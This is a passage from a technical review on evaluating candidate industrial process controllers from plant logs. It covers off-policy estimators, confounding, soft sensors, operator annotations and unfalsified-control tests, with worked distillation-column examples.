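The second problem is that equipment changes. Suppose a valve setting of 42% gave a yield of 94% last winter, when the condenser was clean, and gives 92% now that the condenser has fouled. In a log with equal numbers of records from both winters, the average yield is 93%, and reweighting the actions cannot correct that. Engineers can discard the older records or add a measure of fouling to the description of each situation, but either change leaves fewer matching records for each situation. Weighted and doubly robust estimators reduce noise,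 as the survey notes, but solve neither problem.

### Records near a switching point

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate the effects of actions from the logs of an existing controller that always acts the same way in the same conditions, provided its rule has switching points. Suppose a building's cooling system runs one chiller below 24 °C and two above. Hours at 23.9 °C and 24.1 °C are almost alike apart from the second chiller, so the difference in their average reward estimates the second chiller's effect. Social scientists call this regression discontinuity.

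The method gives each action an *approximate propensity score*, the share of situations in a small neighbourhood where the rule would choose it. Far from the switching point the score is 0 or 1, and on the boundary it is 0.5. The analyst keeps only the records whose neighbourhood contains both actions and fits the difference in reward, β. With two actions the estimate is

V(candidate) = V(incumbent) + β × (share of situations where the candidate runs two chillers − share where the incumbent does).

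If running the second chiller adds 3 units of reward an hour and the candidate controller would run it in an extra 10% of all hours, the estimated average gain is 0.3 units an hour.

The method assumes that β is the same everywhere. A second chiller surely has a larger effect at 32 °C than at 24 °C, and Narita and colleagues accept that the assumption may be implausible in some applications. Without it, the estimated β applies only at the boundary. We can then use the method to decide whether to switch at 23.8 °C instead of 24 °C, but not to assess a controller that behaves differently all day.

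In their simulation with an entirely deterministic incumbent, the method had a typical error of about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression model. The comparison favoured the method, because the simulated rewards satisfied the constant-β assumption and the regression model had the wrong functional form. They also applied the method to coupon data from Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace. Customers whom the company's rule had selected for coupons spent less on average than the others, by 17% of mean spending. Near the cut-off, the method estimated the effect of a coupon at between +35% and +92%, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. The raw difference was negative because the rule tended to pick people who rarely bought anything. The correction is persuasive, but the coupon data contain no true value to check it against, and the estimate from the narrowest neighbourhood had a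 standard error of 59 percentage points.

The method doesn't work for a PID loop because the valve moves smoothly with the temperature, so nearly identical situations never lead to clearly different actions. The method also covers only single decisions and doesn't account for their later effects. For example, running a second chiller now changes the temperature an hour later.

Other recent work on deterministic logs gets variation from other sources. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in which items people click, but a valve has no equivalent. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, such as other hospitals or countries. A company with three similar columns, each run at a different reflux, might do something similar, but it would have to show that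 the columns differ only in ways the logs record. The method also covers only *contextual bandits*, problems where no decision affects later ones.

### Estimating the difference directly

The owner doesn't need the candidate's value for its own sake. The non-inferiority rule uses the difference between the two controllers, and Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, show that the difference is often easier to estimate than either value. They weight each record by

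(c(u | x) − p(u | x)) / b(u | x),

where p is the controller now in service and b is the policy that produced the log, typically a slightly randomised version of p. Wherever c and p choose alike the numerator is zero, and the record drops out along with its noise.

The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If each value has a standard error of 1 point of yield and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.45 points, a substantial improvement when the non-inferiority margin is half a point. The difference has a smaller variance than the candidate's value alone whenever the covariance exceeds half the variance of the estimate for p. Controllers that seldom agree usually won't meet this condition.

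The pairwise estimates detected true differences more often than separate estimates did, both in simulations with 5 to 15 possible actions and in others with continuous actions. Jeunen and Ustimenko also trained recommenders for a short-video platform and tested them on millions of users. The pairwise version raised the platform's reward measure by 0.14 to 0.32%, and the ordinary version, in a different test, raised it by 0.04 to 0.27%. These ranges overlap, and the live tests evaluated the method for training a policy rather than for predicting its performance.

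Like ordinary importance sampling, the method needs a randomised log. If the incumbent b always chooses 40% and the candidate would always choose 42%, every record gets a weight of −1. With an average yield of 92%, the candidate's estimated yield would be 92 points below the incumbent's.

### Charging for what the log does not cover

Another response to missing overlap is to assume the worst yield on every day when the candidate disagrees with the incumbent. The simplest bound of this kind needs no model. Suppose the candidate agrees with the incumbent on 95% of days, the incumbent's average yield is 92% both on those days and on the rest, and the engineers are sure that no valve setting under consideration could bring a day's yield below 80%. The candidate's average is then at least 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 80 = 91.4%, which is 0.6 points below the incumbent's and just outside the 0.5-point margin.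 A candidate that disagreed on 4% of days would pass, with a worst-case shortfall of 0.48 points. Namkoong and colleagues trace such bounds to Manski's work in 1990 and find them too conservative to show which of two actions is better. The bounds can still show that a candidate that changes very little is within the margin, provided one day's setting doesn't affect the next day's situation.

Steege and colleagues built pessimism into the training of their incinerator controller. They grouped similar situations from seven days of data, made a histogram of the recorded actions in each group, and filled every empty bin with an artificial record whose value was below the lowest in the group. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a controller trained without the artificial records kept the pole up for 5 steps, and one trained with them kept it up for all 15,000. The engineer chooses the size of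 this penalty, so although it keeps a controller near familiar actions, the value it assigns to an untried action isn't an estimate of how that action would perform.

*A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization* (Feng, Siemens, 2022) bases the penalty on the data. It trains several neural networks on the same plant log and measures how much their predictions disagree, on a scale κ from 0 to 1. It then multiplies any positive predicted reward by 1 − κ. The aim is to penalise settings the log covers poorly without penalising ordinary process noise, since a noisy but familiar setting may still be good.

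When Feng replaced more and more of the inputs with random values, the networks' disagreement rose and then fell. Far from the data, each network predicted such a wide spread of outcomes that the predictions resembled one another. A penalty based only on disagreement would therefore penalise the actions least like those in the data too little. Feng also gives a very low reward to any action whose predicted spread exceeds a threshold.

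The method outperformed several alternatives on one discrete and one continuous industrial control problem, but its results are harder to use as acceptance evidence. With a predicted yield of 92% and κ at 0.05, the penalised yield is 87.4%. That reduction is nine times the non-inferiority margin, and there is no basis for treating 87.4% as a 95% confidence limit. Such penalties are good for keeping a controller away from unfamiliar conditions, as they did in the simulated reactor of Chan and colleagues, but they don't measure the remaining risk.

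### Varying the valve on purpose

If the log lacks variation, operators can add some by randomising their control decisions. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how a company should randomise its current decisions so that it can evaluate a new policy later. In a simulated recommender with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations from a log that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from uniformly random choices. If the log omits an action that the new policy would take, the estimate has a bias that no amount of data removes. An action that is logged only rarely makes the estimate noisy, since the variance grows with c²/b.

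One of their results is that when the policy under evaluation is deterministic, as a frozen controller normally is, the most precise estimate comes from a log of running that policy itself. On a column, collecting that log means a plant trial. An owner who isn't ready for a trial is left with planned variation.

Estimating performance from randomised logs takes longer than running a trial. In the earlier yield example, a trial needed about 198 days under each controller, 396 in all. Suppose the operators instead draw the valve setting at random each morning, choosing 42% on a tenth of days and 40% on eight-tenths. Comparing a candidate that always chooses 42% with an incumbent that always chooses 40% then takes about 1,110 days for the same precision. The column spends only 111 of those days at the unproven setting, but the comparison lasts three years, during which the condenser fouls and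 is cleaned at least once.

Drawing a setting at random once a day instead of once a minute avoids multiplying ten or a thousand ratios together, but it limits the method to candidates that change a setting daily. The plant has to record the probabilities as well as the outcomes, and keep every setting within limits that the operators accept as safe. Douglas and colleagues studied single recommendations, where one choice has no effect on the next situation, and their evidence comes from theory and simulation. I know of no reason the principle should fail on a plant, but nobody has measured how well it works there.

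### Estimators trained in advance

A newer idea is to learn the estimation method from data. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) generated thousands of artificial decision problems, each with a log, a candidate policy and the policy's exactly computed value. They trained a neural network, InCOPE, to predict the value from the log and the policy. It can then estimate the value for a new problem in one pass, without further training.

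The method was tested on grid navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and intensive care, using logs of 4 to 160 runs. Versions trained separately for each domain had average errors 19.7 to 67.1% lower than those of the best of six established estimators. All four problems have a finite set of situations and actions, and none is industrial.

The extra accuracy comes from the artificial problems used for training. When the researchers replaced the rewards in those problems with random ones, the error on the tumour task rose from 0.66 to 3.83. When they retrained the network without the log, its error in grid navigation rose only from 0.785 to 0.812, so the log contributed almost nothing there and the network was mostly predicting what such problems usually look like. On vehicle dispatch, removing the log tripled the error.

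For a column, the training problems would have to be simulated columns close to the real one. Where the log has no overlap, the estimate would come from those simulations, and an owner could easily mistake it for evidence from the plant's own records.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Records near switching points (Narita and colleagues) | A known rule with thresholds, and an effect that is the same everywhere | Simulated single decisions; Mercari coupons |
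| Pairwise estimation (Jeunen and Ustimenko) | A randomised log with overlap | Simulations; a short-video platform |
| Low values for untried actions (Steege and colleagues) | A penalty chosen by the engineer | Simulated pole balancing; a working waste incinerator |
| Penalty for model disagreement (Feng) | Several models and a threshold | Two industrial control problems, offline |
| Planned variation (Douglas and colleagues) | Permission to randomise, and time | Simulated recommendations |
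| Pretrained estimator (Yu and colleagues) | Artificial problems that resemble the real one | Four small non-industrial problems |

The two remedies with industrial tests both train a cautious controller. None of the methods that estimate a candidate controller's value was tested by comparing a prediction made from a plant log with the controller's actual performance in the plant.

### What the operators knew

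Human operators vary their actions, so the log of a hand-operated column may well have overlap. But operators also act on information that the log doesn't contain, such as the sound of a pump, a smell near the condenser or a phone call from the unit upstream. If the conditions behind these cues also affect the outcome, an estimate from the log will attribute to the action a result that it didn't cause, a problem statisticians call *hidden confounding*.

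Suppose the feed is easy to separate on half of all days and difficult on the rest. The yield is 95% on easy days and 89% on difficult ones, whether the valve is at 40% or 42%. The upstream operator phones each morning to say which kind of feed is coming. The column's operators choose 42% on four out of five days when they expect easy feed, and on one out of five when they expect difficult feed. The log records the valve position and the yield but not the call.

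The 42% days then average 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 89 = 93.8%, and the 40% days average 90.2%. A candidate that always chooses 42% seems to gain 3.6 points over one that always chooses 40%, although the valve setting makes no difference and either candidate would average 92% in service. Overlap is perfect because each setting occurs on half the days, and the effective sample size looks adequate. A longer log would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

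Much weaker influences distort the estimate when decisions follow one another. Namkoong and colleagues construct a case in which the error grows with every step even though the actions have no effect. In the column example, suppose the call now describes the feed for a run of ten decisions and barely sways the operators, who choose 42% with probability 0.55 after good news and 0.45 after bad. For a single decision, the estimate for always choosing 42% is 92.3%, only 0.3 points too high. But runs with 42% at all ten decisions are about 7.4 times as likely after good news as after bad, so they average 94.3%, and the estimate is 2.3 points too high.

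*Sensitivity analysis* determines how strong such an influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The usual measure of strength is Γ, the largest factor by which hidden information can change the odds of one action against another. In the ten-decision example, the odds of choosing 42% are 1.22 to 1 after good news and 0.82 to 1 after bad, so Γ is 1.5. In the one-decision example, they are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so Γ is 16. The analyst computes the worst value consistent with each Γ and finds the Γ at which the candidate no longer looks better. The operators then judge whether the real influence could be that strong.

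A crude bound divides positive returns by Γ. At Γ = 1.5, this would turn an estimated yield of 92.3% into 61.5%, which is too low to be useful to the owner. Namkoong and colleagues derive a tighter bound for cases where hidden information affects a single known decision. In a simulation of sepsis patients where the true Γ was 5, their bounds distinguished policies with and without early antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6, while the crude bounds did so only up to 1.75. When hidden information can affect every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that they stop being informative near Γ = 1.5.

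The single-decision case occurs in plants, for example when an operator looks at a batch of raw material, chooses a recipe and leaves the rest to an automatic sequence. A column under manual control all day is much closer to the bad case. Later work covers some intermediate cases. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds a policy's value over an unlimited horizon when the hidden factor is fixed at the start or follows a stationary pattern. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) treats hidden factors that are redrawn at each step. Information an operator gets from a phone call typically holds for a few hours, so it fits neither description well.

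A PID loop responds only to its measurements and settings, so a log that contains them leaves little room for hidden confounding. But the loop never varies its response, so its logs lack overlap. Logs with overlap therefore tend to come from plants where operators had unrecorded reasons for what they did. Planned random variation addresses both problems, because it varies the actions independently of anything the operators left unrecorded. Even one random choice a day between two settings that the operators consider equally safe would give these estimators sound records to work with, provided the operators follow it on the days when they would rather not.

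## Scoring records that carry no outcome labels

The estimators in the previous section need a reward for every record, even if the valve setting was randomised, and daily laboratory tests can't supply that many. Engineers can instead compute a score from the logged data, estimate the missing quantity with a model, or ask people who know the column to judge the records.

### Rewards written from the specification

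The simplest approach is to turn the plant's specification into a formula over logged measurements. For the column, a daily cost in euros might be

cost = 30 × steam + c × off-specification product + 0.05 × valve travel,

with steam and product in tonnes and valve travel in percentage points. The reward is the cost with its sign reversed. The steam bill gives the 30 and the price of a valve overhaul gives the 0.05. The cost of a tonne of off-specification product, c, is harder to pin down, and it can decide which controller wins.

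| Per day | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 60 t | 56 t |
| Off-specification product | 2 t | 3 t |
| Valve travel | 400 points | 800 points |
| Cost if c = €50 | €1,920 | €1,870 |
| Cost if c = €200 | €2,220 | €2,320 |

If the plant has spare capacity to distil the bad product again, €50 a tonne is reasonable and B is better. If it has to sell the product as a lower grade, €200 is reasonable and A is better. The two controllers break even at €100, which is worth reporting because managers may be able to agree that the true cost is above €100 without agreeing on what it is.

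The shape of a penalty matters as much as its size. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) both evaluated rules for giving hospital patients potassium, but they scored the resulting blood test differently. Both give a reward of 1 inside the normal range. Outside it, *CANDOR* gives 0, while *APRIL* gives a reward that falls along a bell curve, exp(−½(d/2.5)²), where d is the distance to the nearest limit. The normal range for potassium starts at about 3.5 milliequivalents per litre. A patient at 2.5, which is dangerously low, gets 0 in *CANDOR* and 0.92 in *APRIL*. *APRIL* uses the same width of 2.5 for sodium, where normal levels are around 140, and a patient 5 units below that range gets only 0.14. An engineer who copies a penalty from one control loop to another can easily create the same mismatch between the penalty's width and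 the variable's scale.

### Soft sensors for slow measurements

The cost formula requires the amount of off-specification product, which a soft sensor can estimate between laboratory tests. Lawrence and colleagues describe how plants usually build one. Engineers choose inputs that affect purity, such as temperatures, pressure and reflux flow, and remove outliers and gaps. They discard every input record that has no matching laboratory result. With three tests a day and a record every minute, this leaves 1,095 records a year out of 525,600. They fit a model to some of these, starting with a linear one, and check it on the rest. If it does well, they run it live and compare its estimates with new laboratory results before any control loop uses it.

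Few publications on soft sensors report use in a plant. Lawrence and colleagues classified 534 publications and found that 414 used industrial data, 107 used simulated data and 13 reported use in a plant, although companies may not publish everything they install.

The matching step has to allow for delay. If someone draws a sample at 08:00 and the laboratory enters the result at 11:00, the result belongs with the inputs from 08:00, or from 07:50 if the liquid takes ten minutes to reach the sampling point. A model fitted to the 11:00 inputs would relate purity to conditions three hours after the sample was drawn, when the operators may already have corrected any fault.

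Soft sensors also drift as equipment fouls and feedstocks change, and fewer than a third of those in the survey adapt to new data. A common remedy is bias updating, in which engineers subtract some or all of the sensor's latest error from later estimates. If the sensor estimates 99.3% and the laboratory measures 99.1%, the error is 0.2 points. This corrects a steady offset but not a wrong response to changing conditions.

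*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* points out that soft sensors fitted to past records can be very inaccurate in situations the records don't cover. This is the main worry when a new controller takes over. The paper's example of a column separating methanol from water suggests how this could happen. At constant pressure, a cooler column top means a purer top product. If the operators always held the pressure constant, a soft sensor can estimate purity from temperature alone and still pass every check against the log. Suppose the new controller saves steam by lowering the column pressure by 0.05 bar. Methanol's boiling point falls by about 1.3 °C, so the top runs cooler at the same purity, and the soft sensor wrongly shows a purer product. A learning algorithm rewarded on that estimate would tend to lower the pressure further.

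Operators' corrections can also bias a soft sensor. Operators open the reflux valve when purity falls, so high reflux may coincide with low purity in the log, even though more reflux makes the top product purer. A soft sensor that takes reflux as an input can learn this reversed relation. It will predict well while the operators stay in charge, but it will underestimate the purity achieved by a candidate controller that uses more reflux.

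The same paper proposes a soft sensor based on a dynamic simulator, which calculates how the column changes over time from physical laws. The simulator receives the same valve movements as the plant, and software adjusts it until its temperatures and flows match the measured ones. Engineers can then read the purity from the simulator. In a test at a working plant, the estimates were consistent with measurements. A simulator based on physical laws should extrapolate better than a fitted curve, but its purity estimate can be wrong even when every temperature matches.

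### Correcting many estimates with a few true results

Even a biased soft sensor can be useful if the laboratory keeps testing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few true measurements. Let f be the soft sensor's estimate and y the laboratory result, with N untested hours and n tested ones. The estimated average purity is

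θ̂ = (average of f over the N untested hours) − (average of f − y over the n tested hours),

and its 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(s_e²/n + s_f²/N),

where s_e is the standard deviation of the sensor's errors and s_f that of its estimates.

Suppose the laboratory tests the column's product once a day for 100 days, at a randomly chosen hour. The soft sensor's readings average 99.30% over the other 2,300 hours, and in the 100 tested hours they are 0.12 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 99.18%. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points for the sensor's errors (s_e) and 0.37 points for its readings (s_f), the interval is ±0.03 points. The laboratory results alone, with a standard deviation of 0.40 points, would give ±0.08 points, and matching the combined precision would take about 560 tests. The soft sensor alone would give 99.30 ± 0.02%, which excludes the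 corrected estimate because the interval does not account for the sensor's bias.

A soft sensor whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 points would make the interval wider than it would be with laboratory results alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies every f by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the soft sensor. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice makes its variance no larger than that of an estimate from laboratory results alone.

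The basic method assumes that the tested and untested hours come from the same distribution. If a laboratory always samples at 08:00, when the column has settled after the shift change, its results show the sensor's error only at that time of day. Extra samples taken because something looked wrong also distort the correction, by overrepresenting the hours when something looked wrong. The correction must use laboratory results that engineers did not use to fit the sensor. The interval treats hours as independent, so it will be too narrow if the sensor's errors persist from one day to the next.

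A soft sensor often smooths out extremes, so it can get the average purity right and still miss most of the off-specification hours. When the off-specification share matters more than the average, engineers can correct it directly by applying the same formula to a yes-or-no variable for whether the product met the limit.

In every case, the correction holds only for the controller that was running when the laboratory took its samples. The 0.12 points are the sensor's error while the operators were in control. Correcting for that error improves the baseline, but a candidate that lowers the pressure may produce a quite different error, so its trial needs its own laboratory samples.

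### Asking the operators

Operators can judge aspects of control that no formula captures. One way to collect their judgement is to show them charts of two four-hour stretches and ask which the controller handled better. A common model converts the answers into scores R:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A)).

A score difference of 1 means operators prefer A 73% of the time. Engineers can fit a formula for R to a few hundred comparisons and use it to score the whole log. But these scores have no units, so they can't be compared with a margin of half a point of yield. They also reflect the operators' tastes. An operator who dislikes frequent valve movements may mark down a controller that makes them, even if it holds purity steadier. Giving the same pairs to several operators shows how far they agree, which matters if their judgements are to count as verified labels under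 Annex 22.

Rankings cover only what happened, so to evaluate a candidate controller that would have acted differently, engineers can ask what the column's yield would have been with the valve at 42% on a day when it was at 40%. The answer is called a *counterfactual annotation*. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) presents a method for using these annotations.

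Adding annotations to the log as extra records doesn't work. Suppose half of all days have easy feed and earn a reward of 1, and half have difficult feed and earn 0, whatever the valve setting. Every controller has an expected reward of 0.5. The log has one day of each kind, and an operator correctly says that the easy day would also have earned 1 at the other setting. If this annotation is added as a third record, easy feed looks twice as common as difficult feed, and the estimate for a new controller can rise to 0.67.

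Tang and Wiens instead split each record's weight between its real outcome and its annotations. If operators annotate every untried setting and the shares are equal, the estimate for a candidate that always chooses 42% is a plain average over all days. It uses the measured yield on days when the valve was at 42% and the operators' answer on the other days. For the earlier log of 1,000 days, it averages 100 measured yields and 900 operator answers.

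Sequences of decisions are harder to annotate because the annotator has to estimate the total future reward after a different action, assuming that the candidate controller makes every later decision. Operators don't know how the candidate would behave, and would more naturally answer as if they stayed in charge. Tang and Wiens compared both kinds of answer on a simulator of sepsis patients, using 50 logs of 1,000 patients each and rewards between −1 and 1.

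| Use of annotations | Typical error | Correct verdicts on whether the candidate is at least as good | Worse candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% | 33.7% |
| Added as extra records | 0.128 | 50.0% | 11.6% |
| Reweighted, candidate continues | 0.013 | 95.7% | 4.5% |
| Reweighted, incumbent continues | 0.070 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| The same, corrected with a model fitted to the log | 0.028 | 90.1% | 4.2% |

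Adding annotations as extra records let few bad candidates through, but only because it also rejected 78% of the good ones. With the more realistic annotations, uncorrected, more than a fifth of the worse candidates still passed. Large random errors in the annotations did little harm. The annotations came from the simulator's own values, not from people, so the experiment shows how much good annotations would help but doesn't test whether experts can provide them.

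### What happens when the experts are wrong

Systematic errors are more serious. A doubly robust estimator predicts each outcome and then corrects the prediction with real records. *CANDOR* compares using annotations in the prediction, in the correction, and in both. The estimate remains unbiased even with biased annotations if they are used only in the prediction, but any use in the correction carries their bias into the result. In tests on simulated patients and on hospital records, using annotations only in the prediction was the most robust method.

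Logged days at the 42% setting correct an operator's mistaken forecast for that setting, just as they correct a model's. Without such days the mistake would go uncorrected, so the guarantee in *CANDOR* requires overlap, meaning that the log includes the settings the new controller would choose, as well as known action probabilities. Annotations can make an estimate less noisy, but where the log has no overlap, the estimate depends entirely on the operators' opinion.

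Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate when an annotation is worth having in this safer estimator. Considering one setting in isolation, the first annotation does no harm if

ε² ≤ (1 − b) × [(n + 1)σ²/n − Δ].

Here ε is the annotator's average error, b the probability that the incumbent chooses the setting, n the number of real records behind the prediction, σ² the variance of real outcomes, and Δ the extra variance of the annotations. For a setting with ten real days, b = 0.1, σ = 2 points of yield, and Δ = 1, the first annotation is harmless if the annotator's average error is below 1.75 points. If the annotator is 1 point too optimistic, the estimate is best with two annotations, but with five it is worse than with none, because the error they share doesn't average out.

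Xiang and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that spreads a budget over several annotators. It reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% in a simulated clinical problem. In a test built from 6.1 million records of students' answers, with three language models as annotators, it reduced the error by 10.8%, about as much as 12% more data would. They leave human annotators to future work. Their method needs an estimate of each annotator's error, which a plant could obtain by asking operators to predict the yield on past days whose results they haven't seen. The operators' errors may be larger for settings that nobody has tried.

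*APRIL* reports bigger gains, also with language models. The models read a patient's record and predicted the blood test after a different dose, and a formula converted the prediction into a reward. When the log came from patients on low doses and the policy under evaluation gave high ones, the annotations cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The benefit levelled off after roughly 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Where the two policies agreed, there was little error to remove. Asking for a measurable quantity instead of a score is worth copying, because engineers can check the answers against real measurements. The predictions may be less accurate for an industrial column, because medical reference works describe the effect of a potassium infusion but no equivalent source describes how a particular column responds.

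*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used judgements from real experts. The study covered 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn or another terminal event came first. Three to five clinicians estimated each of those patients' chances of recovery. The study concerns prediction rather than off-policy evaluation, but it shows that a model fitted closely to expert opinion can become less accurate on known outcomes. A model trained only on known outcomes differed from the clinicians' estimates by 0.41 on average. Training it to agree with them reduced the gap to 0.05 but raised its squared error on the known outcomes from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient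 a 50% chance.

Shen and colleagues treat the clinicians' estimates as beliefs, since nobody can find out whether they were right. A plant owner can often test operators' estimates. If operators say that a setting of 42% would give a yield of 96%, the owner can often try that setting for a few days.

### When the actions are missing

Some logs have outcomes but no record of the valve. If a flow meter sits on the same pipe, engineers can often work backwards. For a valve whose capacity rises in proportion to its opening,

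flow = K × opening × √(pressure drop),

for a liquid as dense as water. With K = 50, a flow of 20 m³ an hour at a pressure drop of 1 bar means that the valve is 40% open. If the pressure drop rises to 1.21 bar, the same opening passes 22 m³ an hour. An engineer who assumed a constant pressure drop would conclude that someone had opened the valve to 44%.

Without a flow meter, engineers can fit an *inverse model*, which estimates each action from the measurements before and after it, on a period when the plant did record actions. This can work when each action changes the measurements in a distinct way. If raising reflux by one notch lowers the top temperature by 1 °C, the drop should stand out from sensor noise of 0.1 °C. The method fails when colder cooling water produces the same drop, or when an operator opens and closes the valve within an hour and the data historian keeps only hourly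 averages.

Small errors in the inferred actions matter because off-policy evaluation gives rare actions large weights. If a log has 800 days at 40% and 100 at 42%, and the inverse model misreads 2% of the 40% days as 42% days, it adds 16 false records to the 100 real ones. About one in seven of the records that support the candidate is then wrong. The inference can also be circular. A model that infers the action from the temperature that followed will tend to find a strong reflux move wherever the temperature fell sharply, which makes strong moves appear to work well. Flow readings avoid this because they measure the action, not its result. For a handwheel in the yard with no meter nearby, the practical answer is to start recording its position.

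### Treating unlabelled records as worth zero

Training a controller from logs requires a reward for every record. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits a reward model to the labelled records and uses it to fill in the rest. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving unlabelled records a reward of zero often produces good controllers too. The zeros are wrong and introduce bias, but the records still show how the process responds to each action, and the benefit of the extra data can outweigh that bias. Reweighting the records reduces the bias.

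That finding applies to training. In an evaluation, counting untested days as zero lowers the estimated yield. If the laboratory tests one day in ten and the average yield is 92%, the log's average becomes 9.2%. The zeros also distort comparisons between controllers, unless the laboratory tests every kind of day equally often. If two valve settings both yield 92%, but the laboratory tested 12% of the days at one setting and 10% at the other, the first averages 11.0% and the second 9.2% solely because the first was tested more often.

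Shen and colleagues describe an older practice in medicine of counting every unknown patient outcome as bad, which produces models that largely learn to predict when doctors chose to stop treatment. A similar problem would arise in a plant's log if the laboratory skipped its tests during start-ups and the missing results were filled with zeros. Every start-up would then look like a failure, and a candidate controller could raise its score by avoiding start-ups.

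## Control-theoretic tests on recorded data

Control engineers have long asked whether recorded data can rule out a controller that wasn't running when the data was recorded. *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) develops a theory for doing this without a plant model. The theory can reject a controller before anyone puts it in the loop, and it doesn't need the overlap on which off-policy evaluation depends. A second approach fits a set of possible plant models to the data and tests the candidate controller on every one. Both approaches assess stability and speed of response, not yields or costs.

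### The set point that would explain the record

A proportional controller moves the valve in proportion to the error:

u = k(r − y).

Here y is the column's bottom temperature, r its set point and u the position of the steam valve, all measured from their normal values. The gain k is in percentage points of valve opening per degree. Suppose the log contains y and u from a day when the operators were in charge. The engineer works out which set point would have made the candidate choose the operators' valve position:

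r̃ = y + u/k.

For a general controller K that acts on the error, *Simple controller design to achieve iso-damping robustness* (2024) gives the *fictitious reference* as r̃ = K⁻¹u + y, where K⁻¹ maps the controller's output back to its input.

If the set point had followed r̃, the candidate would have moved the valve exactly as the operators did, and with the same disturbances the column would have produced the same temperatures. The log is therefore also a closed-loop record of the candidate's response to r̃, a set-point history that nobody chose. If that response breaks the specification, the data have *falsified* the controller.

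Suppose the specification allows at most 60% of any error to remain at the next reading, ten minutes later, whether the temperature falls short or overshoots. Four readings are enough to test two gains.

| Reading | Temperature y (°C) | Valve u (points) | r̃ for k = 1 | Error remaining | r̃ for k = 5 | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.4 | 150% |
| 2 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.8 | 200% |
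| 3 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 | 50% | 0.0 | 150% |
| 4 | −0.6 | – | – | – | – | – |

At the first reading, a controller with a gain of 1 would have opened the valve by 2 points only if the set point had been 2.0 °C. The temperature then rose to 1.0 °C, halving the error. A controller with a gain of 5 would have made the same move for a set point of only 0.4 °C, so the rise to 1.0 °C overshoots by 0.6 °C, or 150% of the original error. At every reading, this controller would have left the temperature further from its target than before, so it fails the test. A gain of 0.4 also fails because it is too sluggish, leaving 76 to 80% of each error. Only the gain of 1 passes.

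Brozenec, Tsao and Safonov (2001), in *Controller validation*, note that such a test works on data from an open loop or from another controller's closed loop, and makes no prior assumptions about the plant or the noise. Without those assumptions, however, a disturbance can make a good controller fail. If warmer feed had raised the third reading by 0.3 °C, a controller with a gain of 1 would have had 70% of its error left and would also have failed. A practical specification needs to allow for disturbances, and choosing how much to allow requires an assumption about noise.

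### What survival proves

In vocabulary taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, a hypothesis that has survived every test so far is "unfalsified", which is weaker than validated. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) explains this distinction and applies it to models of a plant's uncertainty, but the distinction holds equally for controllers.

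A controller can survive the test because nothing happened in the record. If the column sits at its normal temperature with the valve still, y and u are both zero, so r̃ is zero, there is no error to correct, and every gain survives, including 5. A month of steady production may therefore eliminate fewer controllers than one hour in which the operators moved the valve a good deal. Even when the record contains a lot of movement, the test covers only the set points that the formula produces. The gain of 1 has survived set points of 2.0, 0.0 and −1.6 °C, but it might behave quite differently after a change of 10 °C.

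The choice of cost function also matters, because many versions of the method rank candidates by a cost instead of applying a pass mark. The sum of squared errors is the obvious choice, but it works badly here because the fictitious error r̃ − y of a proportional controller is always u/k, whatever the temperature did. In the example, the squared errors add up to 9.0 for a gain of 1 and 0.36 for a gain of 5, so this cost ranks the controller that overshoots as better, and would rank a gain of 50 as better still.

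A suitable cost has to become large when the loop is unstable, a property known as cost-detectability. *Simple controller design to achieve iso-damping robustness* uses the data to reconstruct how the closed loop would respond and compares this with a desired response. An extremely large cost indicates instability before anyone installs the controller. According to the paper, an earlier tuning method based on the fictitious reference can produce controllers that destabilise the loop.

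### Why neural networks seldom fit the test

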